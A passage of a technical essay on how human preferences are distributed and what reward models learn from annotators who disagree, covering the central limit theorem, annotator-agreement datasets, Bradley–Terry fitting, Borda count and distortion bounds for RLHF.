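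If the influences are numerous, small, independent and additive, the theorem implies that their sum is approximately normally distributed. But Lyon argues that scientists often cite the theorem without checking those conditions, even in textbook examples such as the weights of loaves of bread. If a baker measures everything precisely except the flour, the loaves' weights depend mostly on the errors in the flour, so the theorem wouldn't explain a bell curve in the weights.

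Preferences can have a dominant cause too. Suppose 25 small influences each move a person by 0.1 in either direction, and one large influence, perhaps religion, moves them by 2. The small influences add up to a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the population forms two camps, centered at +2 and −2. The large influence accounts for 94% of the variance. If it accounted for less than half, the camps would overlap enough to form a single peak, so a single peak doesn't prove that all the causes are small.

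Lyon considers separating out the large causes and applying the theorem to the rest, much as Galton did in 1875 for the size of fruit. In the two-camp example, this would justify a normal distribution within each camp but not across the whole population. Lyon also worries that removing every large cause may leave too few causes for the theorem to be useful.

Culture can divide a population even when no single cause is large. Suppose that in one culture each of the 100 influences has a 70% chance of pushing upwards, while in another, equally large culture each has a 30% chance. The average person in the first culture is at +4, a position that only one person in 25,000 reached in the earlier example, and the average person in the second is at −4. Across both cultures, any two influences have a correlation of only 0.16, but the population still has two widely separated peaks because each culture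 shifts all 100 influences in the same direction.

The effects of different causes may also multiply rather than add. Suppose each of 100 influences either multiplies or divides the strength of a person's preference by 1.1. The logarithm of the strength is then a sum, so it is approximately normal, and the strength is approximately lognormal. The median strength is 1, the mean is 1.57, and about one person in 100 has a strength above 9. If each factor were 1.01 instead, 95% of people would be between about 0.82 and 1.22, and the lognormal curve would be hard to distinguish from a normal one.

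Lyon reports that Limpert and colleagues, in a 2001 study of normal and lognormal distributions in science, found no original measurements that fitted the normal but not the lognormal. They also argued that quantities that can't be negative, such as height, can't be exactly normal. This argument applies to the strength of a preference but not to its direction, because people can favor either side. It is plausible that influences on a preference multiply rather than add if an experience affects people more when they already care about the subject, but that is a hypothesis about how preferences form and can't be tested with the central limit theorem.

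The last premise is finite variance. If a few causes are enormous, sums may approach a stable distribution other than the normal. A stable distribution keeps its shape, apart from position and width, when independent copies are added, and the normal is the only one with a finite variance. The Cauchy distribution is also stable, and the average of 1,000 independent Cauchy values is exactly as spread out as a single value. In an intermediate case, where the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, averaging 1,000 values narrows the spread by a factor of about 10, compared with 32 when the variance is finite. Ratings on a scale with fixed endpoints can't have infinite variance, so this problem is limited to open-ended quantities.

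Lyon also objects that a sum that is normal on one scale won't be normal on every other scale. If the length of an object is normally distributed, its weight generally isn't, because weight depends on the product of three dimensions and the density, yet both are natural things to measure. Anyone who claims that preferences are normally distributed therefore has to specify the scale and explain why the causes add up on that scale.

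Looking at data is safer than guessing about causes, though people can misread data too. According to Lyon, Charles Sanders Peirce analysed 24 sets of about 500 reaction times in 1873 and concluded that all of them were normal. Wilson and Hilferty reanalysed the same data in 1929 and found that none of the sets were normal. Theodore Micceri later reported similar departures from normality in hundreds of sets of test scores.

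### Can anyone test Thurstone's normal curve?

Thurstone used a normal curve to define the scale in his model of comparisons. He justified this choice on the ground that it agreed closely with experimental data, not by appealing to many small causes.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens called this reasoning a "rope trick", because a researcher can stretch or squeeze a scale until almost any set of measurements forms a bell curve. Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, replied, much as Thurstone had, that the trick can fail when the same scale must produce a bell curve for each of several items. In their main example, people sort items into ordered categories, from worst to best. The categories may differ in width, but each category must have the same width for every item.

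Suppose people sort two answers into five categories, from worst to best. The shares for the first answer are 2%, 14%, 68%, 14% and 2%. The shares for the second, which divides people, are 25%, 24%, 2%, 24% and 25%. Opinions of the first answer can be normally distributed only if the middle category is about twice as wide as each category next to it, and opinions of the second only if it is about a thirteenth as wide. The same category widths can't meet both conditions, so at least one of the distributions isn't normal.

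Adams and Messick had no statistical test of how much of a mismatch could be due to chance, and they suggested judging it by eye if necessary. They also cite Rozeboom and Jones, who found that the average positions of items hardly change when the normal assumption is wrong. A researcher can therefore get a reasonable ranking of answers from a model that badly describes the people who judged them. But the method still needs some assumption about shape. Without one, every set of data would fit, and the method would determine only the order of the categories, not the distances between them.

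### Normal error bars around the wrong number

The central limit theorem also applies to many estimates that are not simple averages, such as maximum likelihood estimates, which are the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term for each independent respondent, so its slope is also a sum. Random variation in the slope is therefore approximately normal in a large sample. The estimate is usually where the slope is zero, so its error is approximately normal too.

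This remains true when the model is wrong. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, shows that the estimate θ̂ then approaches a value θ*, which gives the highest average log-likelihood in the real population. This is the closest that the model can get to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Under suitable conditions,

√n (θ̂ − θ*) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V/J².

V is the variance of one respondent's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood, and J measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at its peak. If the model is correct, V equals J and the variance V/J² simplifies to 1/J. Statisticians call the general version the sandwich formula because, with several parameters, V appears between two copies of the inverse of J.

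*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that when a model is wrong, its maximum likelihood estimates approach a well-defined limit, which may not be the correct value of the quantity the researcher wants. It also shows that the standard statistical tests are invalid in this case, and proposes replacements. Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, thinks it would be foolish to assume that correct models are common.

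Suppose an analyst surveys 1,000 people from the two camps but assumes that they form one normal group with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate of the mean still approaches the correct value, 0. J is 1, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. V is the true variance, 4.25, so the sandwich formula gives the correct standard error, √(4.25/1,000), or 0.065.

If the analyst instead estimates both the mean and the variance, and uses the fitted curve to calculate the share of people within 0.5 of the average, the result will be about 19.2%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. The true share is about 0.1%. The sandwich formula correctly describes how much the estimate would vary between surveys, but they would all give nearly the same wrong answer. A larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

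If a reward model is based on the wrong model of choice, its scores may still have nearly normal errors, but centered on the wrong values. This can happen when developers fit one Bradley–Terry model to people who disagree. Geyer cautions that the theory gives no way to tell whether a particular sample is large enough, and recommends checking by simulation. The classical theory also assumes a single best set of parameters, but in a neural network many different parameter settings produce identical scores. Error bars therefore make sense for a reward model's scores but not for its individual parameters.

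## What shapes do measured human preferences have?

Measured preferences have no typical shape. Some ratings come close to a bell curve, while others cluster at one end of the scale. For many pairs of answers, people are split over which is better. People within a country differ from each other more than national averages do. Most surveys use scales that can't record extreme preferences, so whether preferences have heavy tails is largely unknown.

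### Test scores are rarely normal

The classic check on real distributions is *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures* (Micceri, 1989), which examined 440 sets of scores from achievement and psychological tests. According to *CLT and Sample Size*, each set covered between 190 and 10,893 people. Every set differed from a normal distribution at the 1% significance level. Their tails ranged from as thin as those of a uniform distribution to as thick as those of the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. Some sets were as lopsided as an exponential distribution, and some had several peaks.

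Micceri's list of shapes is more informative than the failed normality tests, because with 10,000 people a test can detect a departure from normality that is too small to matter. The thickest tails on the list are those of the Laplace curve, which shrink exponentially and so aren't heavy in the strict sense.

Test scores don't measure what people value, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences. But a test score is usually the sum of answers to many questions, so test scores should be more likely to follow a bell curve than opinions on a single question.

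### How often annotators disagree

In the early years of RLHF, developers often reported a single number, the share of comparisons on which two people agreed. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports about 73% for the annotators who produced the model's training data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) gives about 63% for the data Anthropic released in 2022. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

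An average agreement rate of 63% between two people could mean that every comparison divided people about three to one, or that everyone chose the same option in 26% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest. Researchers need several judgments of each comparison to tell these cases apart.

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they declared a tie in 26% of judgments, excluding comparisons with very long texts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted a comparison as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference. By that definition, 39% of comparisons were divided in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each answer. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% of comparisons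 in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, compares MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. Two experts who judged the same comparison gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. In the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as a minimum because these comparisons are probably easier than average.

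Yet both groups ranked the six language models in the dataset identically, because many of the disagreements cancel out when averaged. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching from one group to the other would change the ranking 86% of the time. Groups that agree about which language models are best may still disagree about many of the individual answers that reward models learn from.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a dataset in which five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed only about a quarter of the time. Fang and colleagues list PersonalLLM among datasets with many split votes, but those votes come from reward models, so they aren't evidence about human disagreement.

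### Mistakes, ambiguity and real differences

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness or confusion, and better procedures reduce it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. For helpfulness ratings, it rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after the team clarified the instructions, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and filtered the ratings.

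The filtering excluded about half the annotations. When five people rated an answer, the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. If the ratings were 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the team would drop both 1s, whether those raters were careless or had different tastes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subjective preferences can cause such differences. High agreement in a published dataset may therefore partly reflect which ratings were discarded.

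Zhang and colleagues went back to the unfiltered ratings. Three of them read 50 comparisons that had divided raters from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and noted why people might have disagreed, allowing several causes per comparison. The most common cause was length, noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one comparison, someone had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. The readers noted an unclear request in 20% and 22% of cases, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%.

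The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That seems plausible for length and style, but the researchers inferred the annotators' motives. A reader can usually think of a good reason to prefer either answer, which doesn't prove that the annotator had it. The researchers' own labels also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

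Many comparisons have no single right answer. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to classify 150 comparisons from six datasets. For 106 of them, a majority of the annotators judged that the prompt had more than one correct answer. In 26, the two answers were paraphrases of each other, so people who had to choose may have picked at random.

People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, annotators judged 75 comparisons a second time and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%.

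Saravanan and colleagues' method would subtract this inconsistency from the disagreement between people, but these figures come from different tasks, people and scales, so the result would mean little.

### What people say they want from language models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries and asked what mattered to them in a language model. Participants answered on a slider from "strongly disagree" (recorded as 0) to "strongly agree" (recorded as 100). Most agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. Ratings for these qualities had means of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16, with a long tail towards disagreement.

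Opinions differed much more about whether a model should reflect the user's values. Kirk and colleagues call this distribution almost normal, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. That is close to the standard deviation of 28.9 that would result if every position on the slider were equally popular. A normal distribution with the reported mean and spread would put about 6% of people beyond the ends of the slider. The ratings may look normal in the middle, but we can't tell from them whether the underlying opinions have normal tails.

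The slider hides even more of the variation in how strongly people feel when most of them agree. If the mean is 88 and the standard deviation is 15, the top of the scale is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who would like a model to be factual and someone who cares only about factuality may both choose 100.

The participants then talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. Their stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices, so a distribution of stated preferences may not describe the preferences that people act on. No model satisfied a majority. In the sample designed to represent the United States, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random.

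PRISM's regional results should be interpreted cautiously. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia, but Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people are noisy. Jha also points out that PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so it can't show how two people would judge the same answer.

### Differences between countries and within them

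In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in moral dilemmas, from people in 233 countries and territories. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, they estimated how much features such as age or the number of people changed the chance of being spared. They then used an algorithm to group countries with similar estimates.

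"The Moral Machine Experiment" grouped countries into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster includes many Asian countries, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing younger people was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

These are clusters of national averages, so they don't imply that people fall into three groups. Suppose 70% of people in one country would spare the younger person, compared with 60% in another. Two people from the first country would agree 58% of the time, two people from the second 52%, and one person from each 54%. The averages could put the countries in different clusters even though nationality hardly affects how often two people agree. This kind of algorithm can also divide a smooth spread into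 groups, so the clusters don't show gaps between groups of countries. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, used three large international surveys to separate variation between countries from variation within them. Country accounted for only a small share of the variation in most values, and people across countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like a good marker of a shared national culture.

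When country explains only a small share of the variance in a value, the distributions for different countries overlap heavily. For example, if country explains 10% of the variance, and both national averages and individual scores within each country are normally distributed, two randomly chosen countries would typically have averages about 0.38 within-country standard deviations apart. Their distributions would overlap by 85%. A random person from the country with the higher average would score higher than a random person from the other country only about 60% of the time.

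However, small differences can add up if they consistently go in the same direction. In the earlier example of two cultures and 100 influences, culture explains only 16% of the variance in each influence but 95% of the variance in their total. Cultures can therefore be distinct even if nationality explains little of the variance in each value, although nationality is then a poor guide to a person's position on any one value.

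*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with chatbot answers. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four answers to each. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either secular against traditional values or self-expression against economic and physical security. Two answers represented the opposing sides, one was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

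The researchers scored each person on both contrasts by averaging over the answers that person chose. The scores had a single peak near the balanced position, but substantial numbers of people in every country held each of the four combinations of values. This supports Fischer and Schwartz's view that values vary widely within countries.

Averaging can produce a single peak even when people disagree about each prompt, so the peak doesn't show that they agree. Suppose each score is an average over seven prompts, every prompt divides the population equally between two sides, and a person's choices on different prompts are unrelated. More than half of people would then choose each side three or four times, and fewer than 2% would choose the same side every time, so the average scores would have one peak in the middle. Two camps that always chose opposite sides would still produce two peaks,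 so the survey is better evidence against camps of that kind.

Zhang and colleagues also built the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinions split on individual prompts.

They took care over which answers people could choose from. When language models generated four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%. A dataset may show broad agreement simply because people with traditional values were offered no answer that reflected them.

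### How strongly people care

There is little good evidence about whether a few people care vastly more than everyone else. Preference datasets usually have only a few levels of preference strength. Answers about money have no obvious upper limit, but they are hard to interpret.

In a typical survey of willingness to pay, researchers ask each person whether they would pay a certain amount for something, such as protecting an endangered bird, and vary the amount between people. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, address the common problem that many people still say yes to the highest amounts. The estimated average then depends on what the researchers assume about even higher amounts. Suppose 10% of people say yes to the highest amount, $1,000. If none of them would pay more, this 10% adds $100 to the population's average. If the share who would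 pay x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5 above $1,000, they add $300. If it falls in proportion to 1/x, the average is infinite.

People who say yes to a hypothetical price may also be expressing approval without being willing to pay. Real payments avoid that problem but depend on wealth, so a heavy tail could come from a few very rich people rather than a few very strong preferences.

Quadratic voting is meant to measure the intensity of people's preferences without using their own money. Each person receives the same budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so each additional vote uses more credits than the last. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people to either a quadratic voting survey or one with ordinary rating scales. They found initial evidence that quadratic voting more clearly measures the preferences of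 the most intensely motivated people.

But a budget of 100 credits limits everyone to ten votes on any one issue, however much they care. Because everyone has the same budget, the votes show how much a person cares about an issue relative to the other issues on the survey, not relative to how much other people care about it.

### False peaks

The way people use a rating scale can create peaks that don't exist in their opinions. Suppose opinions are normally distributed, and careful use of a five-point scale would put 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% of people in the five categories. Now suppose half of the people, whatever their opinion, choose only the lowest or highest category, depending on which side they favour. The shares become about 28%, 12%, 19%, 12% and 28%, so the histogram has three peaks instead of one. If this habit is more common in one country than another, the two countries may appear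 to have differently shaped preferences even if they differ only in how they use the scale.

Something similar may have happened in a later HelpSteer dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, with labels from −3, if the first answer is much better, to +3, if the second is. The labels had peaks near −2 and +2 in the general, science and programming parts, but a single peak near 0 in the multilingual part. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the researchers suggest that the company that supplied the other annotators may have trained them to make stronger judgments. They also mention that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

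Even the real peaks in this dataset reflect differences between comparisons, not groups of people with opposing preferences. Each label is the average of three annotators' scores for one comparison, so two peaks mean that the annotators usually found one answer clearly better, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. The team also removed comparisons on which the three closest scores differed by more than two points, so the published labels leave out many of the comparisons that divided people most.

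### Testing for peaks and tails

A statistical test can show whether chance could explain a second peak. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) proposed the most common one in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of people at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve with that shape that is closest to the data's cumulative curve, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. Researchers then compute the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. If the dip in the data is larger than 95% of these, they reject the hypothesis of a single peak.

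The test assumes continuous measurements. On a five-point scale, every answer is one of five values, so each value can look like a separate peak. The test can also miss real groups, because two equally large, normally distributed groups merge into a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At 2.5 standard deviations, the valley between the peaks is only 13% lower than the peaks, so detecting it takes a large sample.

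Most preference datasets have far too few judgments per comparison to test directly for several peaks, so claims about them often rest on indirect evidence. For example, Wang and colleagues reported that their reward model predicted more peaks where repeated human annotations disagreed more.

The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill introduced in 1975, is a standard method for measuring heavy tails. It assumes that beyond some cut-off, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. To estimate α, the researcher divides each value above the cut-off by the cut-off, takes the logarithms, averages them, and divides 1 by that average. With 100 values above the cut-off and a true α of 2, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4. If only the top 1% of people belong to the tail, collecting those 100 values takes about 10,000 respondents.

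The Hill estimate also depends on the cut-off. The strengths in the earlier example of 100 multiplying influences of 1.1 are roughly lognormal, and their Hill estimate is about 2.2 using the top 10% of people, 3.1 using the top 1%, and 4.4 using the top 0.01%. A researcher who had only the top 10% might conclude that the tail is much heavier than it is.

The estimator can also err in the opposite direction when the scale has a maximum. On a slider that ends at 100, with a cut-off of 90, no value can exceed the cut-off by more than 11%. The estimate of α is then at least 9.5, which indicates a very thin tail, however strongly some people feel.

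## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons learns roughly how often each answer beats the others. This can rank answers differently from average utility, mainly because someone who already picks the same answer nearly every time can't show an even stronger preference.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad and colleagues describe an option that most people like a little and a minority strongly dislikes. Suppose 70% of people value the option at +1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the alternative is much better on average.

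Each person chooses according to the logistic curve, L(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is their utility for the option. People at +1 choose it 73.1% of the time, and people at −10 choose it about once in 22,000 comparisons. The option therefore wins

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.005% = 51.2%

of all comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model gives it a score of log(0.512/0.488), or about +0.05, so a system trained on that score would slightly favour the option. A single person with a utility of −2.3 would choose it only 9% of the time.

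The score has the wrong sign because the logistic curve flattens out. If the minority valued the option at −1,000 instead of −10, the average utility would fall to −299.3, but the option would still win just over 51% of comparisons.

Near zero the curve is almost straight, so averaging choices there is nearly the same as averaging utilities. If all the utilities were a tenth as large relative to the noise, at +0.1 and −1, the option would win 44.8% of comparisons and get a negative score, which matches the sign of its average utility. Noisier choices can therefore bring a reward model's ranking closer to the ranking by average utility, but estimating it then takes more comparisons.

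Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for the effect of disagreement:

average of L(z) ≈ L(average z) + ½ L″(average z) × variance of z.

L″ measures how the curve bends. It is positive when the average is below zero and negative when the average is above zero, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. Disagreement can't push the win rate past 50% when utilities vary symmetrically, but it does in the skewed 70/30 population. The approximation is only useful when disagreement is modest. It gives 44.6% for the milder population, close to the true 44.8%, but 95% for the original one, where the true win rate is 51.2%.

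### Borda count

With more than two answers, each answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting ranking is the same as that of Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over people and alternatives.

This version of the proof leaves out a technical penalty on large scores. It assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank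 the answers in the same order as their observed average win rates.

The theorem applies to any "hidden context", Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model can't observe. Examples include the annotator's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

Borda count can understate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If each person always chooses the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Suppose one person's utilities are normally distributed across the possible answers. An answer two standard deviations above that person's average is at the 97.7th percentile, 47.7 points above an average answer. Improving it by another two standard deviations adds only 2.3 points, although the gain in utility is the same.

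In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of the comparisons if every student consistently chooses the answer they prefer, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

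### A normal distribution is not enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. For normal deviations, having the same distribution means having the same spread. People disagree more about some answers than others, so the spreads will often differ.

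Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C. Everyone values A at 1 and C at 0, but utilities for B are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 5. B beats A in 53.7% of comparisons and C in 61.1%, for an average win rate of 57.4%. A beats B in 46.3% of comparisons and C in 73.1%, for an average of 59.7%. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.74 for A, 0.68 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks A first, even though B has the highest average utility and beats A in most of their direct comparisons.

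Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the majority favours the option with higher average utility in every pair. Even a better method cannot always recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons, for reasons the next section explains.

### How much does each person count?

Aouad and colleagues describe the problem as a change in how much weight each person gets. As in the mixed logit model, β is a person's list of weights for the features of an answer. Let X be the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison. If X is normally distributed around zero across the dataset, the fitted reward model's weights are proportional to

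the average over people of w(β) × β,

where w(β) is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, and p is the person's probability of choosing the first answer. Average utility would use the plain average of β.

The formula follows from how the model fits the data. Fitting makes the average of X times the predicted choice probability, taken over the dataset, equal to the average of X times the observed one. When X is normal, Stein's lemma turns each average into a list of weights multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve.

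The slope is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone whose choices are nearly certain. Suppose there is only one feature, X has a standard deviation of 1, and β is +1 for 70% of people and −10 for 30%. Then w is 0.207 for the majority and 0.039 for the minority, and the weighted average is

0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.039 × 10 = +0.03.

The model learns that people like the feature, although the average weight is −2.3.

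With normally distributed X, a person's total influence, w × β, levels off as their preference gets stronger, because w falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference. This differs from Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that, in the limit, the model ignores the people who care most. In the one-feature example, the size of that influence is 0.207 when β is 1, 0.393 when β is 10, and never more than 0.4. A person with very strong preferences therefore has about twice as much influence as someone whose β is 1, but even stronger preferences add almost nothing.

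This result assumes a normal distribution for the answers in the dataset, not for the people. If developers choose pairs of answers that differ in unusual ways, the formula may not hold exactly.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the standard method in a simulation. They based 200 artificial personas on real people's survey responses and had a language model estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The fitted weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the reward model disagreed with average utility on about 12% of pairs. Their sign estimator, which changes how the model penalises wrong predictions, reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8%. Some of the error probably came from limited data, since there were 2,880 weights to estimate. Personas played by a language model may also disagree less than real people do, or about different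 things.

### When do the data fit a Bradley–Terry model?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a single set of strengths can reproduce the odds for every pair of answers to a prompt if and only if, for any answers A, B and C, the odds of A beating C times the odds of C beating B equal the odds of A beating B.

The example with normally distributed utilities fails this test. The odds that A beats C are 2.72, and the odds that C beats B are 0.64. Multiplying them implies that A beats B 63% of the time, but the true figure is 46%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model can't always represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model.

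Data can also pass the test when people disagree sharply. With only two options, some score difference always reproduces the win rate exactly. The score of +0.05 in the 70/30 example fits the comparisons perfectly but has the opposite sign from average utility. A reward model that predicts votes well may therefore estimate average utility poorly.

Pukdee and colleagues also relate the condition to how developers collect data. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent of each other, the data fit a Bradley–Terry model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. For example, an answer that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1. Independence isn't necessary, but any preferences that fit the model could have come from independent data.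 Independence is doubtful when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two answers then share most of their text. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to test for data as complex as text.

If no Bradley–Terry model fits the data, training finds the closest one, as maximum likelihood does with any wrong model, and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a synthetic experiment with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues trained one model on data that fit Bradley–Terry and another on data altered not to fit. Both came close to the same best-fitting scores. But the first model's predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points and the second's by 6.6, and more data wouldn't remove most of that difference.

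### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion. This is the highest average utility that any permitted system could achieve, divided by the average utility of the system a method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

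They assume that every utility is between 0 and 1. A person whose utilities for two options differ by d prefers the better one with probability L(s × d), where s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. Even with unlimited data, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s)

when there are many options. If people choose the worst possible option over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

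In a population that almost reaches this limit, 2.3% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 97.7% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of options splits evenly and the comparisons don't show which option is special. Yet the special option's average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

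Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a system whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted system. It uses win rates directly instead of compressing them into one score per answer. The table gives the bounds for s = 4.6. A KL limit caps how far the trained system can move from its starting model.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
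|---|---|---|
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Grows exponentially with s in the worst case |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | 2.34 | 2.34 |

RLHF does worse with a KL limit because annotators may mostly compare answers that the system can't give. Suppose the system can give answers A and B but not C, and 96% of people value A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, but B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time. If C is 200 times as common in the data as A or B, nearly all the comparisons that involve A or B are against C, so the reward model scores B above A.

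This does no harm if the system can give answer C, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare, training shifts the system towards B, whose average utility is about a fifth of A's. In a similar example with s = 10, A's average utility is more than 300 times B's.

Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't chosen independently. These are worst cases, and the ones with a KL limit rely on annotators comparing answers very different from the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. Their bounds also depend on putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1.

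### Is Borda count a bad target?

These criticisms all treat average utility as the right target. A defender of Borda count could reply that choices don't put people's utilities on the common scale needed to average them. In the 70/30 example, the minority might feel no more strongly than the majority but answer ten times as consistently. Their utility would then be −1, the average would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the reward model's positive score would have the right sign.

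Borda count also limits how much anyone can gain by having extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Pell Grant example to criticise Borda count, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

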